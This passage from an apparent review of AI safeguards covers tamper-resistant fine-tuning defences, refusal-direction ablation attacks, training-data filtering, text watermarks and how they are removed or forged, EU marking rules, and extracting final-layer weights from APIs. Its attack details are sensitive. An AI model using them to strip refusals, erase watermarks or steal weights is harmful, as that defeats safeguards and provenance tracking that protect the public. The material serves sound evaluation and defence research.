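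Even the way testers ask the questions can change the result. The first public TAR model scored about 25 percent on the biology test in the standard format, where a program compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its full answers, it scored over 45 percent. A model could score about as well without knowing the biology, since *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option on this test scores 46 percent. The scores above 60 percent after fine-tuning are much stronger evidence that the model still had the knowledge.

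TAR's designers found that biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities, and they released a corrected model. Changing the question format no longer raised its score. But it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense, and it scored 5 percent on grade-school mathematics, compared with 74 percent for the original model. Its score on the multiple-choice test of general knowledge had fallen by only about 11 points, so that test alone would not have revealed most of the damage. The corrected model also complied with 19 percent of one set of harmful requests unrelated to weapons, compared with 4 percent for the original.

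### The TamperBench comparison

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks. The models had up to 8 billion weights and included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Eight of the attacks fine-tuned the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth altered its internal representations of the text. For each model and attack, a program made 40 attempts with different settings and kept the most harmful result, for a total of 7,560 attempts.

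Harmfulness scores ranged from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective attack was usually fine-tuning that combined harmful training examples with jailbreak wording, but plain harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective. In smaller experiments on larger models, Qwen3-32B scored as high as 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct as high as 0.93, so size doesn't seem to protect a model from these attacks.

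Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10 percent of its starting value. Without this cap, a search for the most harmful model may select one that agrees to everything but knows very little. When they maximised harmfulness alone, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59 to 18 percent. The cap is also needed to judge self-destructive models fairly. If every attack that makes such a model compliant also ruins it, the defence has worked, but a test that measured only compliance would record a failure.

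TamperBench included SDD but not SEAM. Both methods are meant to make harmful fine-tuning degrade a model's answers. Hossain and colleagues protected three models with SDD, and for two of them the average score after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the unprotected model's.

The cap doesn't account for damage the defence itself does, since it starts from the protected model's own score. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, one of the few visible improvements in the study. But the TAR model scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the unprotected model scored about 45 percent. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers, so an attacker would do better to download the unprotected Llama model.

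Some defences did work against much weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps, with 2 percent harmful examples in the training data, and tuned a defence called Booster to resist it. Qwen3-8B's post-attack harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every combination of model and defence in this experiment still scored at least 0.82. A defence like Booster might help a company that accidentally includes some harmful examples when fine-tuning a model on customer records, but it won't stop someone who is trying to remove the safeguard.

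### Attacks that skip the training

TAR and SEAM both assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues instead edited the refusal direction out of the weights of protected Llama-3.1-8B models. This edit takes some matrix arithmetic but no training, so it never triggers SEAM's defence, which damages the model when it is trained on harmful data. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, the edit raised the success rate from 2 to 73 percent against SEAM, from 5 to 26 percent against TAR, and from 13 to 85 percent without either defence.

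These are again best-case figures, which count a request as answered if any of 96 edited versions answered it. Kuo and colleagues also measured what an attacker could achieve with fewer versions, chosen at random or by first testing them on a separate set of requests.

| Edited versions used | SEAM | TAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | 5% |
| 1, chosen at random | 4% | 5% |
| 20, chosen at random | 39% | 19% |
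| 1, chosen by trial | 58% | 6% |
| 10, chosen by trial | 70% | 15% |
| All 96 | 73% | 26% |

SEAM looks just as weak with a realistic budget. An attacker who spends a little time finding a good edit gets a single model that answers 58 percent of the requests. The edit barely reduces general knowledge: a single edited version, again chosen in advance, scored 61.5 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 63 percent before the edit. One well-chosen edit barely affected TAR, but training with TAR had cut the model's general knowledge score from 68 to 47 percent. Kuo and colleagues simulated shorter attacks when training with TAR than its designers had, between 4 and 16 steps, so the original recipe might give somewhat different results. They report conflicting figures for TAR on their other two sets of requests, so BeaverTails is the most reliable comparison.

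The proposed repair, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), simulates the edit during training, as TAR simulates fine-tuning. A program finds which layer's edit would most increase the probability of harmful answers, applies that edit to a copy of the model, and then adjusts the original weights to make harmful answers less likely in the edited copy. On a Gemma model with a billion weights, ART reduced the edit's success rate from 93 to 49 percent. Adding ART to SEAM lowered the rate from 80 to 64 percent, and adding it to TAR lowered the rate from 76 to 55 percent. With ART alone, the Gemma model also refused 11 percent of harmless requests, up from none.

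ART gave no protection against fine-tuning. On the larger Llama model, where a different program judged the answers, it cut the edit's success rate from 99 to 65 percent but left fine-tuning's at about 77 percent. With ART and TAR combined, the edit succeeded 67 percent of the time and fine-tuning 43 percent. Each defence mainly helps against the kind of attack simulated in its training, and attackers can choose another kind. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 study of attacks that need no training, likewise argues that it is incomplete to define tamper resistance as resistance to fine-tuning.

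### Knowledge the model never learned

An attacker can't recover knowledge from weights that never contained it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by removing weapons-related biology from the training data and training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

The filter had two stages. In the first, a program searched the training data for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. About 92 percent of the documents in the main training set contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier checked whether the flagged documents really covered the dangerous subjects. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

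One model trained on data from a strong filter, which removed every flagged document. This cut 8.4 percent of the main training set and 9.4 percent of the set used in the final phase. A second model used the same filter in the main phase but the classifier in the final phase, which lowered the share removed in that phase to 5 percent. A third model trained on unfiltered data. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, with permitted text replacing what the filters had removed.

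The filtered models knew much less of the targeted biology and performed about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. To reduce the effect of guessing, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the test questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test.

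The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the targeted biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text. The filtered models were weakest against attacks on their activations, which raised their scores on multiple-choice questions. The same attacks failed on the second test, so they may have improved the models' guessing rather than recovered any knowledge of biology.

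The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that they cost about $200. O'Brien and colleagues think data will be a greater obstacle than compute. The WMDP documents and test questions, which are only a proxy for weapons knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to produce. Gathering and checking dangerous material could take more money and expertise, although nobody has established how good the data must be for such an attack to work.

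Filtering failed when the attacker supplied the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but an attacker who also fine-tuned the model could get past every combination of defences in the study.

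This failure may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the right paper can also read it. The model would still help if it could explain a difficult paper or combine several. Human experts search the literature better than novices, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this on large models.

Teaching a model false biology didn't help. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model rewrite the dangerous documents to contain errors, then added these versions to the final phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test, perhaps because they learned to guess the answers from text that merely sounded like biology.

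### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help a developer who already has a finished model. Lee and colleagues tried to get a similar result after training through distillation. They took a model that knew a forbidden subject, either Korean or multiplication and division, and suppressed the subject with one of three ordinary unlearning methods. They then trained a second model from random weights to imitate the first model's output probabilities.

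Unlearning may leave knowledge in a model's weights, but a second model trained only on the first model's outputs cannot acquire knowledge that never appears in them. Lee and colleagues found that these second models were harder to retrain on the forbidden subject than the suppressed models they imitated.

This method also doesn't require finding every dangerous document. In the Korean experiment, half the text used for distillation was in Korean, but it did little harm because the new model learned to match the suppressed model's poor predictions instead of the words that came next in the text. The result therefore depends on how thoroughly the subject was suppressed in the first model. Gradient ascent can make a forgotten postcode stand out among the least likely tokens, and a new model trained to match all the probabilities might reproduce that pattern.

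Distillation also takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues trained each copy for as many steps as the original model, so a large commercial model would need something close to a second full training run, which unlearning was supposed to avoid. The experiments used models with at most 500 million weights and attacks of at most 500 steps, so the evidence for distillation is more limited than the evidence for filtering.

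### When dangerous and useful knowledge overlap

Filtering seems to work best on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, and it has worked poorly on general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data without toxic text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that a model needs no specialised facts to be rude or to comply with a harmful request, whereas it can't work out the details of a laboratory procedure from everyday text.

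Data filtering that works in one area of biology may not work elsewhere. Casper and colleagues cite one study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and another in which it failed on a narrow scientific topic. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a failure came from the method itself or from how it was applied. More capable models may also need stricter filters, because they can learn more from fewer examples and may infer a missing fact from harmless ones.

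Even in the successful experiment, the filter removed a lot of harmless text. The keyword search flagged 9.4 percent of documents in the final phase, and the classifier cleared nearly half of them. A better classifier could spare more of the harmless text, but it couldn't help when a document is both dangerous and useful. A virology paper might help someone develop a vaccine or make a virus more infectious. The overlap is greater in computer security, where defenders need to understand how attacks work, and a model that knew nothing about software flaws would be a poor programmer.

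A company that hosts its own model can partly avoid this choice. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training the model without the dual-use material and giving it access to that material, through a separate database, only when trusted users are using it. A filtered model can still use information in its prompt, which is a weakness in an open-weight release because the developer can't control what people put there. A company that hosts the model can use the same ability to provide the material to a vaccine researcher but not to an anonymous customer.

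## Watermarks and control of the sampling step

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that lets someone with the right key recognise a model's writing later. Unlike refusals, filters and unlearning, it doesn't limit the help that the model gives. Most schemes add the pattern during sampling.

A watermark lies in a text's choice of words, so it remains when someone copies the text into an email. Copying the text this way removes metadata, which is information attached to a file, such as a signed record of the program that made it. Watermarking also differs from the AI detectors that some schools use, which guess from a text's style whether a machine wrote it. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) cites research that found several of these detectors biased against people whose first language isn't English. A watermark key is random and unrelated to how anyone writes,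 so a developer can set the rate of false alarms in advance for every kind of writer. A fingerprint, by contrast, identifies a model, for example to show that a rival's service runs on stolen weights, and it needn't appear in every answer.

### Counting green tokens

In 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a scheme that many later ones build on. As Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, describe it, a program combines a secret key with the token or tokens just before the next one, and uses the result to pick a "green list" that looks random. The list holds a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary and changes from one position to the next. The program then adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit $v_w$ of every token $w$ on the list $G_t$:

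$$\hat v_w = v_w + \delta\,\mathbf{1}[w\in G_t]$$

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and those tokens together have a quarter of the probability, their share rises to 48 percent with $\delta=1$ and to 71 percent with $\delta=2$. The watermark has little effect when the model is nearly certain of the next token. A non-green token with a probability of 99 percent keeps at least 93 percent even with $\delta=2$.

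The scheme therefore works better on essays than on computer programs, which leave less choice about the next token. Bakshi and colleagues set a detector to wrongly flag one unmarked passage in a thousand. It recognised at least 91 percent of marked passages that continued encyclopedia articles, books or scientific papers, but only 41 to 49 percent of those that continued Python code.

The detector needs the text and the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are on it. In a text of $T$ tokens by someone without the key, about $\gamma T$ will be green by chance. If the detector finds $G$ green tokens, the test statistic is

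$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each position, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens would contain about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200\times0.25\times0.75}\approx6.1$. If the detector finds 80 green tokens, $z$ is about 4.9. The probability that an unmarked passage would contain 80 or more is about two in a million.

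Short texts give much weaker evidence. If 20 of 50 tokens are green, the share is still 40 percent, but $z$ is only 2.4, and at least that many green tokens appear by chance about 1.4 percent of the time. A university that used this threshold on 10,000 honest short answers would accuse about 140 people.

Some later schemes, including Google's SynthID, leave the token probabilities as they are and use the key to determine the random draw. Averaged over all possible keys, the model's output has the same distribution as it would without the watermark, so a watermark need not make the writing worse.

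### Rewriting the text

Someone who has only the finished text can still change the words. If each green list depends on the previous token, a token counts as evidence only when both it and its predecessor survive the editing. If an editor replaces a fifth of the tokens in the passage above at random, about 64 percent of the neighbouring pairs survive, so the 30 extra green tokens shrink to about 19 and $z$ falls to 3.1. If the editor replaces half the tokens, $z$ falls to 1.2, which unwatermarked text could easily reach by chance.

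One remedy is to choose the green list from the meaning of the preceding text, which a paraphrase mostly keeps. Bakshi and colleagues tested a scheme of this kind, called SIR, by having a language model paraphrase watermarked passages. The detector still recognised about 75 percent of them at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. However, the model paraphrased each passage only once and was told to keep the exact meaning, whereas a person trying to remove the watermark could paraphrase repeatedly or let the meaning change.

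Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the text noticeably worse. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can judge how well a text responds to its prompt and can make small random changes to it. Each change must have a reasonable chance of preserving the quality, and the changes must add up fairly quickly to a very different text.

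In the proof, the attacker makes a random change to the text, keeps the change if the text is no worse, and repeats. This amounts to a random walk through the set of good responses. The starting point depends on the watermark key, because the key influenced what the model wrote, but after enough steps the text is almost independent of the starting point and therefore of the key. The detector then flags it at roughly its false-alarm rate. A developer can't solve this by making the detector more sensitive, because the detector would also flag more human writing.

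The attacker doesn't need the key, an unmarked version of the model, or any idea of which scheme the developer used. The final text doesn't have to mean the same as the original. A student who wants to cheat, for example, can use an essay with a different argument if it would get the same grade.

Zhang and colleagues defend the first premise by arguing that checking a text is usually easier than writing it, and that the watermarked model can itself act as the judge. This is convincing for a news story or a school essay, but less so for a legal opinion or a medical summary. In those texts, a small change can introduce a mistake that only an expert would notice, and many people use a model for them because they aren't experts. The simple version of the theorem also assumes a perfect judge. With an imperfect one, small errors could accumulate over hundreds of changes. However, the premise becomes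 easier to satisfy as models get better at judging specialist writing.

The second premise fails if the prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format. Zhang and colleagues reply that a developer couldn't watermark that answer either, because watermarking also requires many good answers to choose from. Their reply doesn't cover tasks with many good answers that small changes don't connect, as when two programs solve a problem by different methods and any mixture of them crashes. Even if a path exists, the walk may need an impractical number of steps before its result no longer depends on where it started. This probably matters little in ordinary prose, because removing a green-list mark requires only enough local changes to replace most pairs of neighbouring tokens.

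An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports that view. They marked news text from Llama-2-7B with three schemes and attacked it by using a small language model to suggest changes and other models to judge them. The average $z$ fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the Kirchenbauer scheme, from 8.2 to 1.5 for one with a fixed green list, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for one that used the key for the random draw. All three averages ended below 1.645, the threshold for a 5 percent false-alarm rate. A school would want a stricter threshold to avoid false accusations, and the rewritten texts would escape detection even more easily under it.

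GPT-4's ratings slightly favored the original texts, by an average of 0.07 to 0.09 on a scale where 1 would mean a strong preference every time. The average covers only texts from which the attack removed the watermark, so it excludes any loss of quality in texts where the attack failed.

Because the attacker in the theorem needs little access, the result also applies to everyone with more. Weaker watermarks, like refusal, mostly work on people who don't try very hard to get around them, but Zhang and colleagues still expect them to be useful. A watermark that survives copying and light editing can be used to keep a model's output out of future training data, or to catch a student who pastes in an answer unchanged.

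### Many queries, or a detector

A customer who sends many prompts may be able to work out part of the pattern. This is easiest when the green list never changes, because the model overuses the same words in everything it writes. A list that changes with the preceding token is harder to learn, since the customer needs enough examples for each preceding token. Bakshi and colleagues cite two studies that reverse-engineered fixed lists.

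The watermark adds $\delta$ to the logit of every green token, so a customer who knows a fixed green list and can adjust logits could cancel the watermark exactly by subtracting $\delta$ from the same logits, without rewriting any text. With a changing list, the customer would have to work out a new adjustment for each generated token.

Someone with the same knowledge can also forge the mark. By picking green words wherever the sentence allows, they can write a text that the detector attributes to the model. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can damage the provider's reputation, because an attacker can make it look as though the company's model wrote something malicious. Forgery also weakens the evidence against an accused student, who can argue that somebody else planted the pattern.

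Access to the detector helps an attacker both remove and forge a watermark. The attacker in the theorem has to keep changing the text until the mark has almost certainly gone, but someone who can query the detector can stop as soon as it finds nothing, which does less damage to the text. A detector that returns a score would reveal more than one that returns only yes or no, because the score shows whether a single change helped. A company can limit the number of queries and require an account, but a detector that few people can use doesn't help teachers or newspapers much.

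Zhang and colleagues mention a design that partly avoids this conflict. It embeds in the text a cryptographic signature that anyone can check but only the holder of the private key can create. This can make forgery hard even when the detector is public, but it doesn't prevent removal, because the impossibility theorem also covers public detectors.

### Marks inside the weights

Someone who runs a private copy of a model can leave out a sampling watermark without any loss in text quality. To watermark the output of an open-weight model, its developer has to change the weights so that ordinary sampling produces watermarked text.

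Distillation is one way to do this. A program applies the green-list bias to the original model's probabilities, and then trains a copy to reproduce the biased probabilities without any help during sampling. If $p_0$ is the original model, $f_k$ the watermark with key $k$ and $p_\theta$ the copy, training minimises

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(f_k(p_0(\cdot\mid x_{<t}))\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

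where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The original detector then works on the copy's text.

GaussMark is a method that needs no training. The developer adds random noise $\Delta$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to a chosen set of weights and keeps the noise as the key. To test a text $x$, the detector computes the gradient $g$ of the text's log probability with respect to those weights, and then

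$$Z=\frac{\Delta\cdot g}{\sigma\lVert g\rVert}$$

If the marked model wrote the text, the noise probably made that text more likely. The noise therefore tends to point in the same direction as the gradient, which makes $Z$ large. For any other text, the noise and the gradient are unrelated, so $Z$ behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution. The test requires the model itself and more computation than counting green tokens.

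*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) adds the noise, $\Delta$, to the biases in the model's last layer. Each token has its own bias, a constant added to its computed logit. Tokens with a positive $\Delta$ become more common in the output and tokens with a negative $\Delta$ less common. The detector adds up the values of $\Delta$ for all the distinct tokens in a text.

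Christ and colleagues' proof of robustness relies on the geometry of high-dimensional space. With a vocabulary of $n$ tokens, the noise that forms the watermark is a vector of length about $\sigma\sqrt n$. An attacker who doesn't know its direction has to move at random, and a random move of length $L$ goes only about $L/\sqrt n$ in any particular direction. Cancelling the watermark therefore takes a move of length about $\sigma n$, which is $\sqrt n$ times the length of the noise vector, or about 316 times for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The bound in the theorem is lower by a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$, which makes it nearer 80 times if we ignore constants. Christ and colleagues measure lost quality by the distance from the original biases, so a move that long should ruin the model.

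The argument depends on what the attacker knows. Christ and colleagues assume that, as far as the attacker can tell, the original biases are equally likely to lie in any direction from the marked ones. This assumption fails if the developer has already published the unmarked model, because the attacker can subtract one set of biases from the other. A more basic problem, which Gloaguen and colleagues point out, is that no prominent open-weight model has biases in its last layer, so the developer would have to add them. An attacker would then know that the original biases were all zero and could remove the watermark by setting every bias to zero.

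The proof for detection from text also covers only attackers who change those biases, not ones who fine-tune the rest of the model, and it requires long texts. With $\sigma=0.3$, the bound on missed detections gives no guarantee below about 125 distinct tokens, and most responses in the experiments had fewer than 100.

Christ and colleagues tested the method on OPT-6.7B, an older open-weight model, by adding more random noise to the marked biases. When the added noise was as large as the mark, the detection rate stayed above 80 percent for marks with $\sigma$ of at least 0.6. When the noise was twice as large as the mark and $\sigma$ was 1, the detector still caught at least half the responses, although their quality score had fallen to zero out of 100. Random noise is the kind of blind attack that the theorem covers, so these results provide little evidence about an attacker who uses training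 data.

### Fine-tuning, merging and rounding

Most people who change an open-weight model aren't trying to remove a watermark. They fine-tune it, quantise it, or merge it with another model by averaging the weights. A watermark in the weights is durable if it survives such changes.

Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked Llama-2-7B with several methods, modified it, and generated 100 passages of 200 tokens from each version. The table gives the percentage of passages that the detector flagged at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, so an unwatermarked model would score about 5.

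| Change to the model | Distilled green list | GaussMark | Last-layer noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Half the weights deleted | 98–100% | 91–97% | Not tested |
| Merged equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Fine-tuned on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| Fine-tuned on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |
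| Fine-tuned on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |

Each figure is based on 100 passages, so differences of a few points mean little, but the pattern is clear. Quantisation and deletion barely weaken the watermark, probably because both are designed to preserve the model's output, which includes the watermark. Fine-tuning on ordinary text trains the model to imitate writing that has no watermark. Someone who wants to remove the watermark needs only some web pages and a few hundred training steps, without the key or any dangerous material. LoRA fine-tuning weakened the watermark less, but 2,500 steps on web text still cut detection for the distilled green list to 52 percent.

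Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that no existing method was durable. They found that a mark lasts longer if the model sees more marked text. They distilled a green list into a small GPT-2 model, using about 9 billion tokens in place of the original 40 million. With the larger amount, detection after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics was between 91 and 96 percent, compared with 66 percent before. After the same amount of fine-tuning on web text, it was between 79 and 84 percent, compared with 73 percent, which is a smaller gain. Training a large model on that much marked text would be expensive.

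Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, addressed merging by simulating it during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. At every step of distillation, they averaged the model being trained with the unmarked original, in random proportions, and adjusted the weights so that the average still produced marked text. To simulate an open release, they fine-tuned one copy of a marked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on German and another on mathematics, then merged the two.

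In each cell of the next table, the first figure is for standard distillation and the second is for merge-resistant training. The false-alarm rate is 1 percent.

| Model | English text | German text | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As released | 99% / 98% | 99% / 99% | 96% / 96% |
| Fine-tuned on German | 35% / 34% | 14% / 17% | 25% / 29% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics | 35% / 36% | 41% / 40% | 21% / 24% |
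| Equal merge of those two | 35% / 47% | 22% / 70% | 8% / 53% |

Merge-resistant training protects the watermark against merging. On German text and on mathematics, the merged model carried a stronger mark than either model that went into it, perhaps because each had lost a different part of the mark and averaging restored some of both. But the training gave almost no protection against fine-tuning alone, which still removed the mark from most of the text. Scharff and colleagues also merged a GaussMark model in equal parts with its unmarked original, and detection fell from about 89 to 34 percent.

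A month later, in August 2026, Bakshi and colleagues published OpenStamp, which builds the green lists into the final matrix of weights. If $W_U$ is that matrix and $h$ the activations it multiplies, the marked model computes its logits as

$$(W_U+GSP)\,h$$

The matrix $P$ moves contexts with similar meanings close together, $S$ uses the result to select among 254 green lists, and $G$ adds $\delta$ to the tokens on the selected list. In practice, $S$ selects a blend of several lists. Because similar contexts lead to similar lists, the watermark is easier to detect after paraphrasing. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector recognised 91 percent of paraphrased passages from Llama-2-7B and 79 percent from Mistral-7B.

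Quantising either model to 4 bits left detection at 100 percent. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B to follow instructions also left detection at 100 percent on news text, but on answers to instructions the rate was only 70 percent, and it was only 45 percent for Mistral-7B. The lower figures matter more because people fine-tune a model this way to get answers to instructions. When Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned the models with LoRA on about 60 million tokens of web text, detection fell for every method they tested, though OpenStamp kept the highest rate. They didn't test merging.

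OpenStamp's detector compares how likely the text is under the marked model and under the original. The developer has to keep the original final matrix secret, since anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other, so the method can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public. The comparison's typical values also vary between kinds of unmarked text, so the developer can't state one false-alarm rate that holds for every writer. Being able to state such a rate was the main advantage of a watermark over an ordinary AI detector.

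### Forging a mark when anyone can run the model

Watermark forgery is a serious problem for a company that hosts its own model, but Gloaguen and colleagues argue that it matters much less for an open-weight model. Anyone can download the watermarked model, remove its refusals and have it write something vile, and the text will carry a genuine watermark. An attacker therefore gains little by forging the watermark, and a reader has no reason to blame the developer for what someone else did with a copy.

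A watermark in a hosted model's text is evidence that the text passed through the company's service, which may have logged who requested it. In an open-weight model's text, the watermark shows at most that someone ran that model or one derived from it. Forgery could still hurt a person if someone altered their writing to look machine-made.

### The European marking duty

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required many AI companies to mark what their systems produce. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, providers of AI systems must make certain content detectable by machine as AI-generated, and organisations that use those systems must disclose deepfakes and text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a human has reviewed it or exercised editorial control.

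The European Commission published a code of practice on June 10 to help companies comply. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance once the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approve it as adequate.

Anthropic has signed the code. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company commits to watermarking all text from models launched in the EU on or after August 2. The watermarking will apply worldwide, in both its API and its apps. Generated files will carry signed metadata where the product supports it, and older models have a transition period. Anthropic also promises to help outsiders detect the marks, as the code requires, so it will have to decide how much access to a detector it can safely give.

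*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic's watermark contains no information about the user and can't be traced to a particular chat. It also reports how Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, responded to critics who say that watermarks make writing worse. She says that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens after discussing it with the major providers. A threshold of about that length also suits green-list watermarks, because a moderate bias towards green-list tokens is hard to tell from chance in a shorter text.

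Open-weight models get no general exemption, because Article 2 of the Act excludes much free and open-source software but not systems that fall under Article 50. According to a Mondaq article about an earlier draft of the code, providers of generative models would be expected to build in machine-readable marking, with logging or fingerprinting as a fallback where watermarks are unreliable, as they can be for text. Logging does not help once the weights are public.

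A company that offers a public chatbot built on someone else's open-weight model can meet the duty more easily. It is providing an AI system, so it should have to mark the output, and it can use an ordinary sampling watermark because it controls the sampling. Someone who runs a copy of the model at home to write posts under false names has a strong reason not to add a watermark.

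## Secrecy of the weights and knowing which model is served

A company can filter requests, watermark answers and ban customers only while it controls every copy of its model, so someone who steals the weights escapes all these safeguards. Theft would be especially serious for Claude Fable 5, because it has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5.

Outsiders can also learn about a model without breaking in. They can infer a little about the weights from the numbers that an interface returns, and they can train a copy on the model's answers.

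### What the logits reveal

In the last step of its computation, a model multiplies a short list of numbers $h$ by its final matrix $W$ to get a logit for every token:

$$\ell = W h$$

The length of $h$ is the model's width, $d$, which is usually a few thousand. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, so $W$ has 100,000 rows but only $d$ columns. For any prompt, the list of logits is a weighted sum of those $d$ columns. All the lists the model can produce therefore lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace of a 100,000-dimensional space.

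Here is a model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two.

| Token | Row of $W$ | Prompt 1, $h=(3,1)$ | Prompt 2, $h=(1,2)$ | Prompt 3, $h=(2,-1)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 1) | −2 | 1 | −3 |

An outsider who can read the logits sees only the last three columns, but can notice that the third list is the first minus the second. Every further list is also a combination of the first two, so the model's width must be two.

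The first two lists also nearly determine $W$. Side by side they form the matrix $WG$, where $G$ is a two-by-two matrix made of the two hidden lists. The outsider can't work out $G$ from the logits, because a model with $WG$ in place of $W$ and $G^{-1}h$ in place of $h$ would produce the same logits. The outsider therefore knows the ten numbers in $W$ up to a linear change, given by the four unknown numbers in $G$.

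Computers round their results, so lists of logits never fit a subspace perfectly. Researchers collect more lists than the suspected width and compute their singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. The values drop almost to zero after the $d$th.

### What two teams recovered in 2024

Two teams published this attack independently in March 2024. Some commercial interfaces returned log probabilities for only the most likely tokens, but let customers add a bias to any token. A customer could use the bias to move other tokens into the returned set, a few at a time, and then correct their log probabilities for the bias.

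Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They recovered the final matrices of ada (width 1,024) for about \$4 and babbage (width 2,048) for about \$12, both up to a linear transformation. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about \$200 and \$800. OpenAI confirmed that these widths were right and asked the team not to publish them. The team estimated that recovering the final matrices of these two versions would cost \$2,000 and \$8,000, but chose not to do so to protect the weights.

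Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width. The singular values of nearly 6,000 outputs dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Faulty outputs can only make a model look wider, and developers usually choose powers of two, so the researchers guessed 4,096. They also suggested that the model had about 7 billion active weights. This is much more speculative because it assumes the model is about the same size as others of that width.

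Neither team recovered more than a small fraction of any model's weights, which is too little to run a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Carlini and colleagues checked their method on LLaMA-65B, an open-weight model whose final matrix has 32,000 rows and 8,192 columns. Those 262 million numbers make up 0.4 percent of the model's weights. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the other layers, which involve nonlinear steps.

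OpenAI and Google nevertheless changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Even if a provider withholds probabilities, a customer who can set biases can find the logits by watching when the chosen token changes. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no attack that would work without the bias setting, but customers also use that setting for legitimate purposes, such as blocking unwanted words.

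OpenAI now returns log probabilities only when a model runs with reasoning off, and Anthropic already returned none in 2024. These restrictions also block other uses of logits, such as recovering unlearned personal data.

### A signature in the logits

Outsiders can also use the subspace to check whether a provider has changed its model, since two separately trained models almost never share one. Suppose the five-token model's provider returned the logits 3, 1, 4, 5 and 0. The first two match those for prompt 1. Because the subspace is two-dimensional, they determine the other three, and the last should be −2. It is 0, so the provider must have changed the final matrix.

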